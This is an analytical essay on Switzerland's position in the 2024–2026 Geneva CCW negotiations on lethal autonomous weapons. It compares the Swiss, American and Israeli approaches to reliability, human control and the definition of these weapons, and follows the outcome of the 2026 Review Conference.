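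Two years later the Swiss position had changed. According to Swissinfo's *Ban on 'killer robots' faces showdown in Geneva*, Switzerland drafted a proposal for regulation in 2021 and joined the states pushing for legally binding measures. The Federal Council's strategy of February 2022 favoured regulation under the CCW, for example through a new protocol, but left open the option of agreed principles. In March Switzerland (2022) spoke in Geneva for 23 states, including Austria, Mexico and the Philippines. They promised to work towards prohibiting weapons "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements". They accepted that voluntary measures could build confidence but said these could not replace international rules.

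By May 2024 Switzerland had changed its mind about the legal form and was "actively supporting the negotiation of an international instrument", though it still did not want to ban every autonomous weapon. It listed the weapons it wanted prohibited, which addressed Dallafior's complaint that nobody knew what to prohibit.

This position suits Swiss interests. Stephen Herzog of the Center for Security Studies told Swissinfo that Switzerland, a leading country in robotics and AI, feared a complete ban would hurt its exports. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan, a lawyer at a German research institute, thought this fear was only partly justified, because the talks were about the law of armed conflict and had so far not covered export controls. The Federal Council also wrote that some autonomous functions are relevant to the Swiss army, which has no need for weapons outside effective human control. The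 prohibitions would therefore require Switzerland to give up little, but this is not a reason to oppose them.

### Three groups of prohibited weapons

The submission of May 2024 repeats, almost word for word, a list in the 2022 strategy. Switzerland wants to prevent the emergence of weapons

- that are not reliable or predictable enough to act "in line with the intent of a human operator or commander", and any that could operate beyond their defined parameters;
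- whose effects their users cannot limit as IHL requires, for example because they cannot sufficiently restrict the extent and timing of the force;
- that nobody could otherwise use in accordance with international law, in particular IHL and human rights law.

The entry about intent sets two separate requirements. The weapon must be reliable enough to do what the commander means, and it must stay within its defined parameters. Suppose a commander sends the drone to destroy tanks in the northern half of the valley within 30 minutes. If it often mistakes tractors for tanks, it fails the first requirement. If it recognises tanks perfectly but drifts into the southern half when the enemy jams its satellite receiver, it fails the second, even if everything it destroys there is a tank.

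Taken literally, the word "could" would forbid almost anything, since any machine could leave its parameters after some combination of faults. The Federal Council cannot have meant this, because it also recommended fail-safe mechanisms that take effect when a weapon operates outside its mission parameters. These would be pointless if no permitted weapon ever did so. A more workable reading is that engineers must make such failures very unlikely and include a way to stop them.

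Switzerland's *Remarks by the Swiss delegation* (August 2024) proposed prohibiting weapon systems that can set their own objectives, or change their initial programme or mission framework, without human validation. This would presumably allow a drone looking for tanks to pick its own route around a hill, but not to switch to searching the next valley for lorries when it found no tanks, however accurately it identified the lorries.

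If an order is broad enough, almost any strike counts as intended. The requirement that users be able to limit a weapon's effects addresses this problem. A drone sent to attack every warm vehicle in a province would be prohibited under this requirement if it had no time limit or geographic boundary and users had no way to set either, even if it did exactly what its commander intended.

The remaining entry covers weapons that are unlawful for any other reason. The 2022 version mentioned only IHL. The 2024 version added human rights law, an addition that matters mainly outside armed conflict, for instance when police use force.

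It is less clear how much these prohibitions would add to existing law. Switzerland presents all three groups as examples of weapons that would not comply with IHL, and the 23 states it spoke for in 2022 called weapons that cannot be used lawfully "de facto already prohibited". The United States and Israel also accept that some weapons have no lawful use. If the entry about intent only illustrates the rule against such weapons, an unpredictable weapon would remain legal as long as it had some lawful use, such as attacking a lone warship in mid-ocean. If the entry is a separate prohibition, the weapon would be illegal everywhere because it is unreliable. Under the second reading, the Swiss test would add to existing law, but Israel's argument about unpredictable weapons is meant to exclude that reading.

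### What the other weapons would have to satisfy

Switzerland wants any instrument to centre on what is known in Geneva as the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. For weapons that armed forces can use lawfully, it proposes duties to uphold human control and limits on the weapon's parameters and where it is used. The 2022 statement more specifically suggests limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, as well as interfaces that let people understand, interrupt and switch off a weapon in time. These measures are largely the three kinds of control that SIPRI and the ICRC described.

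Some supporters of the approach would not put its prohibitions into a new treaty. In a working paper published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA, 2022), a group of states treated weapons that cannot comply with IHL as already prohibited and called for further work to apply that commitment at national level. A government could probably accept that version and still let its own reviewers decide which weapons are prohibited.

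The Federal Council wrote that the amount of control should vary with the setting, the weapon and the target. A battle tank is almost certainly a military target, so a weapon that attacks tanks generally needs less immediate control than one that attacks people, who may surrender, or bridges, whose military importance can change quickly. Control has to be much finer where many civilians are likely to be present. The council regarded short-range defences against missiles and artillery shells as uncontroversial, and mentioned artillery ammunition whose sensors scan an area for targets. The United States cites the same kinds of weapon as favourable examples.

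In these passages Switzerland's position seems close to Israel's. The Federal Council says that people exercise control through design, testing, legal review and training, and rejects the idea that more autonomy must mean less control. But it insists that the person who decides to deploy a weapon must understand the operational context, and that people should be able to intervene for as long as possible and appropriate, even after an attack has begun. Yaron and Segev did not commit Israel to preserving this ability to intervene.

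Swiss terms can mislead readers who know the American ones. In 2022 the Federal Council called a weapon "partially autonomous" if it selects and attacks targets under human supervision or control, and "fully autonomous" if it can operate outside effective human control. A drone that chooses which tanks to attack, and has a timer and a recall link, is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but would be partially autonomous under the Swiss one. The 2024 submission dropped the distinction and relied on the three prohibited groups.

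### A rule for every state or a goal for one department

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, officials also assess whether a weapon does what commanders and operators intend. They use the assessment to decide whether to approve the weapon, send it back for more work or restrict its use, but American policy sets no general level of performance below which a weapon is forbidden. Under the Swiss proposal, a weapon that performed below a set level would be illegal for every state that joined the treaty, and no defence minister could waive the rule.

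The American term "unintended engagement" refers to an event, while the Swiss test concerns what a weapon is capable of. One mistaken strike would not prove that a weapon fails the Swiss test, and a weapon that had never made one might still fail if engineers found that jamming could send it outside its search area. This makes the Swiss approach closer than the American one to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which also depends on what a system would do if the facts were different.

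In 2017 the United States called the law of war a "robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons, but Switzerland wants states to keep developing the law for autonomous weapons. The American standard of appropriate human judgment is departmental policy, not law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes that standard as current. The Swiss line is not law either, because the Review Conference of November 2026 did not decide whether a future instrument would be binding.

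The American objection that technology would overtake any fixed rule is weaker against the Swiss test, which names no technology. A drone that is too unreliable today would become lawful once engineers made it reliable. But Switzerland wants the prohibitions to cover development as well as use, and nearly every weapon is unreliable early in its development. A treaty would therefore have to judge the weapon a state is trying to build, or the finished product, and allow unreliable prototypes.

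Armies do field weapons with known faults, so a prohibition may be needed even if no sensible army would want the weapons it forbids. Switzerland itself said in 2019 that deploying unpredictable weapons was in nobody's interests, and *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) likewise argues that no organisation wants systems on the battlefield that it cannot control and does not understand. Yet Patriot's developers left some misclassifications uncorrected after tests had revealed them, and an army that is losing a war may accept a much higher error rate than it would in peacetime. A legal minimum would matter most in such cases, though governments are also most tempted to ignore it then.

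### How reliable is reliable enough?

Switzerland gives no figure for a "sufficiently high degree" of reliability. Any figure would be hard to verify for a weapon that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a treaty allowed one wrong strike in 100. If a drone's true error rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance that it would get through 300 independent trials without a mistake would be

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

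If a drone makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its error rate is therefore probably below the limit, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show an error rate below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. They would also have to repeat much of the testing after a major software update, and the results would hold only for surroundings like those of the trials.

A treaty would also have to specify what the percentage is measured against. Patriot's error rate in Iraq in 2003 was tiny as a share of friendly flights but 18 per cent as a share of engagements. The share of engagements is closer to the Swiss concern, because it reflects how often the weapon's force went where its users intended. But it also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the share would have fallen to about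 2 per cent with no change to the system.

By the Federal Council's account, a weapon needs tighter control in a town than in a desert, so it presumably needs to be more reliable there too. This adds to the difficulty, because a prohibition has to classify the weapon before anyone knows where a commander will use it. Negotiators could set a low minimum for all autonomous weapons and leave stricter demands to the rules on use, or they could define reliability for the weapon's planned uses, as legal reviewers already do. Either way, "sufficiently high" would remain almost as flexible as the American "appropriate", though other governments could dispute how a state applied it.

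The state that owns the weapon would be mainly responsible for the measuring. As a party to the 1977 treaty, Switzerland must review new weapons, and its reviewers must explicitly confirm that a weapon complies with international law before the army may develop or buy it. They consider the particular challenges that greater autonomy creates. Further technical tests, which help determine the safety precautions, cover the complexity of the weapon and its surroundings, and the mental workload of the person supervising it. According to the FDFA, Switzerland is also supporting work on standard methods and test protocols, which would at least make different countries' results comparable.

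But the 2024 submission proposes no inspectors and no duty to show test results to other states. An interviewee who discussed the Swiss position with Swissinfo listed checking compliance among the questions governments had yet to resolve. An enemy could learn a weapon's weaknesses from test data, so armed forces have good reason to keep the data secret. Other governments might therefore learn that a weapon was too unreliable only after it had struck the wrong people, and they could not judge from a single incident how often it did so.

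Test results would not settle all of Switzerland's concerns. A drone that passes every trial might satisfy the May 2024 wording on intent even if nobody can explain how its software recognises tanks. In August, however, the Swiss delegation said the "most central point" was to prohibit weapons that lack appropriate human control or judgement, or whose effects people cannot adequately predict, rely on, trace or explain. The drone could be prohibited because people cannot adequately explain its effects. The 2022 strategy has the same inconsistency, since its annex uses the intent test while its main text would prevent weapons "whose functioning cannot be adequately understood".

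The FDFA's list also includes weapons whose repercussions nobody can attribute to a responsible commander. The United States would answer that no such weapons exist, because a commander is always responsible for the weapons under their command. Weapons would fall into this group only if attribution required more than identifying someone in the chain of command, for example that the commander could have foreseen what the weapon might do.

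### When the intent itself is unlawful

If a commander uses the drone to kill farmers, and it finds and strikes them without fail, it satisfies the Swiss test of reliability as well as any weapon could. The *Spotlight Session* paper attributes part of the horror of these weapons to systems "delivering exactly what was intended by human operators".

Under Switzerland's requirement of lawful use, the outcome depends on where the unlawful intent enters. If engineers built the drone to recognise and attack civilians, and it could do nothing else, nobody could use it in accordance with IHL. It would therefore be prohibited, however reliable it was.

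The more likely case is an ordinary anti-tank drone that a commander aims at farm vehicles. None of the Swiss prohibitions would ban the drone, because it has lawful uses. The commander's order is still illegal under existing law. Under the 2024 submission, people must ensure that they use an autonomous weapon lawfully, as they must with any other weapon. Since the commander meant to kill civilians, a prosecutor would not face the problem that arose with Patriot, the lack of a guilty mind. The Swiss approach therefore uses intent to help decide whether a weapon is acceptable, but relies on the law to judge the intent itself.

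A weapon can also be given an unlawful aim without anyone ordering a crime. In a submission on military AI, Switzerland (2025) warned that developers might build overly permissive readings of the law into a system's design or training data, for example by broadening the definition of a lawful target or raising the threshold for acceptable harm to civilians. Such a system could greatly increase civilian harm if used on a large scale. For example, a ministry might decide that anyone carrying a radio near the front is a fighter, and engineers might train a drone accordingly. The drone would then strike shepherds with radios, as its designers and commander intended, and testers would count every such strike as a success in a reliability trial. Reviewers could find the fault only by examining the definition of a target that the testers had used, and the reviewers work for the government that wrote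 that definition.

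## The Geneva text of 2024 to 2026: intent written into the definition

Switzerland had proposed three groups of prohibited weapons, but any of the 128 states in the Geneva talks could block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group of Governmental Experts, revised a single draft, known as the rolling text, to find out what the states would accept. The group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text defines a LAWS partly by whether the attackers have already determined which targets to hit, a criterion close to the Pentagon's.

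### How the draft became a report

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, shows In den Bosch repeating these terms when he opened the last session. The official text is the final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

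The rolling text dates from the group's second session of 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version from November 2024 and several revisions from 2025. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch, also held many informal consultations.

By 18 December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had a five-part draft that included ideas favoured by each of the three governments. The part on weapons and their use set out prohibitions and then limits on the remaining weapons, which is the two-tier approach that Switzerland supports. Another part covered the whole life cycle, as Israel prefers. The part on accountability used an American term in saying that states should provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training to "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements", much as the Pentagon's Directive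 requires.

The draft's prohibitions omitted the Swiss test of whether a weapon acts in line with its commander's intent. The draft instead prohibited using a LAWS whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" in the circumstances of use. This resembles Switzerland's demand that users be able to limit a weapon's effects. Because the prohibition depends on the circumstances, an erratic weapon might still be lawful far from any civilians. A separate clause prohibited making civilians the object of an attack by a LAWS. This covers a commander whose intent is itself unlawful, and it restates a rule that already binds every army.

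In den Bosch issued another version on 5 June 2026 and included it in a draft report in July. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) defended the prohibitions and the definition of a LAWS, writing that the definition "must not be weakened or reduced in scope". Much of the dispute in that session was about whether to weaken or narrow it.

### Paragraph 25 and the targets the attackers chose

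Paragraph 25 contains the definition, which the group calls a characterization because states may later change it. The December draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch explained in March 2026 that he had put "identify" back because several delegations regarded identification and selection as separate phases of targeting.

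The extra verb may narrow the definition, because a weapon has to do all three things to count. If a soldier marked every tank in the valley on a drone's map and the drone then chose which to hit, its owner could argue that a human had done the identifying. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats the ability to select a target without human intervention as the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. The definition in the chair's later text, as quoted by Sari (2026), kept all three verbs but replaced the "operator" with "a human operating the system".

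The December draft also made clear that a system still meets the definition if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. But by the last session, in den Bosch's text also excluded weapons when people have determined the specific target or group of targets. Germany said this excluded systems such as fire-and-forget weapons.

On 31 August delegations argued over where to put the word "specific". The chair had suggested "specific group of targets", but the ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". According to a United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Bangladesh explained that a machine might pick individual targets from a broad category if only the group had to be specific. Requiring each target to be specific would mean that a human must have determined every member of the group. Spain thought that a second "specific" added nothing, while South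 Korea suggested keeping the chair's words and recording a common understanding of them.

In den Bosch did roughly that on 4 September, in a formal session before the group adopted the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he stated for the record that a specific group of targets is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. On this reading, a system remains a LAWS if people specify only a category or class and the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage. He invited comments, and no delegation objected to this part of his statement in that meeting.

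Suppose a scout sees nine enemy tanks leave a depot and drive into a valley. The commander decides to attack that column and launches a missile, which arrives four minutes later, searches one stretch of road and picks which of the nine to hit. If the missile can do no more than this, it falls under the exclusion, because the commander chose the group of targets even though the software chose the tank.

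Now suppose that nobody has seen any tanks. The commander expects some to come through the valley and sends a drone to circle for an hour and dive on any it recognises. The drone is a LAWS because it has to work out which objects belong to the class "tanks in the valley". In 2019 the United States described this use as engaging targets that the operator did not know of when activating the weapon.

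A commander's intention to hit particular targets can therefore take a weapon out of the definition, but an intention to hit a type of target cannot. The Pentagon's Directive separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons in much the same way. The Geneva definition only determines which weapons the rest of the text covers. It does not show that the commander's intention is lawful or that the weapon will hit the intended targets.

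The distinction becomes less secure over time. Ireland objected on 31 August that the operator's assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. In the first case, the column can hardly change in four minutes. But if the commander sent a drone that took 90 minutes to find the column, the nine tanks might have left and others of the same model might have arrived. The drone probably could not tell the difference, and the commander would never have determined the second group. Ireland, Panama and Nigeria supported Brazil's proposal to add a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. The understanding that in den Bosch recorded four days later does not limit how long before the strike the attackers may make their choice.

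He did address another possible loophole. Under paragraph 25, he said, "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". The group had considered definitions based on a system's design purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. An air-defence battery built to stop missiles would therefore count if it could also choose and attack aircraft by itself. That seems sensible after the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, since a designer's purpose does not limit what a weapon can hit.

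The emphasis on capability fits awkwardly with the exclusion. Suppose the commander in the first case uses the loitering drone against the nine tanks instead of the missile. Under the American Directive, the drone is semi-autonomous on that mission and autonomous when it hunts for any tank. Under the chair's understanding, the drone seems to be a LAWS on both missions, because it can always choose targets within a class. The exclusion would then apply mainly to weapons that can only pursue targets people have picked. A government that wants a narrower definition could reply that the exclusion would be nearly pointless if an unused capability could override it. In den Bosch said only that the two sentences must be read together and consistently.

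Some delegations also wanted to narrow the definition by adding a reference to lethal force. South Korea suggested this as a small change that would accommodate them. Panama objected that the law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects civilian property from damage. The December draft already provided that a LAWS is still a LAWS when people use it only to destroy objects or cause injury. In den Bosch kept that provision as part of the same package. Without it, a state might have argued that the definition excluded a drone that destroys empty, parked tanks, even though the same drone would kill the crew of an occupied tank.

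### The clause on human judgement and control

The December draft stated that "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, noted that this clause had moved from the draft's second part to its third. It now stood among the prohibitions and rules on use, beside a list of measures by which states should put it into practice:

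- operate LAWS within a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission;
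- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself;
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict its use to military objects.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike. The commander in the valley could satisfy most of them before launch by choosing the hour, the boundary and a maximum of two strikes. The last measure goes further and, read literally, would advise states not to use LAWS against people at all, since soldiers are not objects.

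The United States, Israel and Russia nevertheless opposed the phrase in 2025, as Reaching Critical Will reported. The United States objected that the phrase was new and that IHL contains no such requirement. This is largely right as a description of existing law, since no general rule of IHL uses those words. Israel had made the same point about "human control". The United States was also wary because, once states accept a phrase as a description of the law, others can later use it as a standard for judging American weapons.

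According to a United Nations transcript, a defender of the concept replied during the final week that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible if an autonomous weapon violates IHL or is involved in a war crime. The American answer, that commanders and operators are responsible whatever weapon they choose, looks weaker after the Patriot cases. Investigators could name everyone in the chain of command, but those names did not show who could have prevented the mistake.

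Another answer is that a new phrase can still be given a clear meaning. The measures in the December draft explained what judgement and control would involve, a method in den Bosch also used for other disputed terms by adding text on what they meant in this context. The objection from existing law also has limited force in talks about a possible new instrument, which may contain new rules. It is stronger against anyone who presents the phrase as an existing legal requirement.

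Russia was less hostile to the idea than its opposition to the phrase suggests. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting held a week after the group finished, records Russia calling human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but wanting each state to decide what form it should take. The disagreement was therefore about whether other states could hold a government to a particular description of that control, rather than whether people should control these weapons.

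In the final wording, the phrase became "control and human judgment". Turkey used these words on 4 September and in den Bosch used them in his summary, both without "context-appropriate". In the December draft, "human" could apply to both judgement and control. In the later phrase it stands only before judgement, so a government could read "control" as the ordinary military control that a headquarters exercises over its units. But dropping "context-appropriate" removes a qualifier that a state might have used to argue that its context required very little control.

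The range of law that this control should uphold may also have narrowed. The December draft referred to "international law, in particular IHL", while the summary by in den Bosch referred to international law applicable in armed conflict. He had aligned this clause and the one before it with language that all parties had already accepted in the CCW's preamble. The broader wording would have been more useful to Switzerland, which had added human rights law to its own proposal in 2024, especially for police use of such weapons outside armed conflict.

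By then paragraph 36 contained the measures for exercising control and judgement. In den Bosch had adjusted it on 3 September as a compromise between delegations. Subparagraph (d) evidently dealt with changes to a weapon's mission, judging by the reading Turkey put on record. Turkey said the provision does not rule out autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand.

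Navigation is uncontroversial, but self-protection could include the use of force. If a commander authorises a drone to hunt tanks on a road and to defend itself, and an anti-aircraft gun on a nearby farm fires at it, the drone might attack the gun without further human approval. Turkey could reply that the commander approved this in advance, but a commander who had studied only the road would know nothing about the people living on the farm.

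Turkey also declared that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It understood every "must" in the text as reflecting only the obligations each state already had. It noted that it is not a party to the 1977 treaty on the conduct of hostilities, which the United States and Israel have not joined either. It did not want the text to become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

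One government's statement does not determine the meaning of a text that 128 governments accepted. But Turkey's view of the text's legal status was close to that of states that wanted more. Portugal said on 3 September that the group was neither negotiating a treaty nor developing new international law, and France also reminded delegates that the text was not a treaty. The main disagreement was about what should follow, since France expected to refine the elements in future work, while Turkey wanted them to remain a record of where states agreed.

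### What the group deleted in the last week

The most important deletion concerned making and acquiring weapons. The December draft provided that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, except for small numbers needed for training or developing countermeasures. On 3 September, in den Bosch removed the whole paragraph. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations states already had. He suggested that the issue might return in negotiations on a future instrument.

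His reasoning was careful, but the result suits states that want fewer limits on development. A ban on using a weapon takes effect when an army goes to war, and by then that army or another country may already have stockpiled the weapon. Switzerland had wanted its prohibitions to cover development as well as use. The agreed text still refers to legal reviews of new weapons, which may stop an unlawful weapon earlier, but each government conducts its own. Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address weapons transfers or the risk of weapons ending up in the wrong hands. Austria and Brazil regretted losing the paragraph, but neither made its return a condition of agreement.

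A smaller change affected what users must know. Under the December draft, states were to ensure that operators and people in the chain of command understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. In den Bosch thought understanding was difficult to ensure, so he changed the text to require that these things *can* be understood. The engineer who knows that a drone confuses tractors with tanks in low winter sun could meet that standard by writing this in a manual, even if the commander never opened the manual. Training and guidance might still give the commander that knowledge, but actual understanding is no longer the text's goal.

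He also removed a reference to technology from a paragraph on the application of IHL, because some rules concern specific weapons and do not apply to others. That change seems mostly technical. Austria later complained more generally that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that the outcome was "quite below our expectations".

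Switzerland defended the remaining text on 3 September, and evidently did not see the absence of its own test of intent as a reason to reject it. Its delegate said that many elements fell short of Swiss ambitions, but called the text a "possible landing zone" and a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward. Switzerland would judge the final version by whether it preserved existing IHL, kept clear prohibitions alongside effective regulation, and offered a basis for the next phase of work. It warned that any further deletion could endanger the whole package.

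The American suggestions that other delegates discussed in public were modest. South Korea reported that the United States wanted "a human being" instead of "a human", and a clearer expression than "functionally integrated" for the way a weapon's components work together. South Korea supported both changes. Israel asked to speak on paragraph 25 on 1 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The group discussed the most contentious clauses, including those on the human role, partly in informal evening meetings, so the public sessions show only some of what each government sought.

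On the last afternoon, Robert in den Bosch suspended the meeting and "stopped the clock", a diplomatic term for continuing past a deadline. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) reported that the group reached consensus that night. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen announced the agreement the next day, before the text was public. Neither the United States nor Israel blocked the report, though either could have.

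### The vote in New York and the decision in Geneva

The report recommended that the CCW's Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. It did not recommend negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Austria told the preparatory meeting in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the issues left over from the last week.

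In October, a group of seven states proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, while Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant conference committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

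Løvold reported that on 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution urging the CCW parties to start negotiating an instrument on these weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Switzerland did not, but Løvold does not name the states that voted in favour or abstained.

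The American and Israeli votes are consistent with their acceptance of the September report. The report's list of elements was non-binding, so accepting it left both governments free to oppose a treaty. Supporting the resolution would have meant taking the next step. The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution called for "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding. The campaigners' count of 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to one is a better guide, but a majority cannot decide the matter in Geneva.

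The conference opened on 16 November under a Swiss president, Julien Thöni. It was due to end on the 20th but ran until early on Saturday the 21st, and it produced no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, the parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument and left its legal form open. According to JURIST, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL governs autonomous technologies.

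The new mandate kept Schialer's two-year timetable but not his commitment to a protocol. It is somewhat stronger than the 2023 mandate, which called only for elements of an instrument. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) nonetheless called the result a minimal consensus. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted and said it would delay prohibitions on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

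The Swiss foreign ministry took a more favourable view. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reported that the ministry called the decision a significant step forward. Switzerland had a stake in that judgement, since its ambassador had presided over the compromise. Thöni and the ministry correctly pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. But the same rule will apply when the group finishes its draft in 2028 and recommends whether it should be binding, and the CCW has not adopted a new protocol since 2003.
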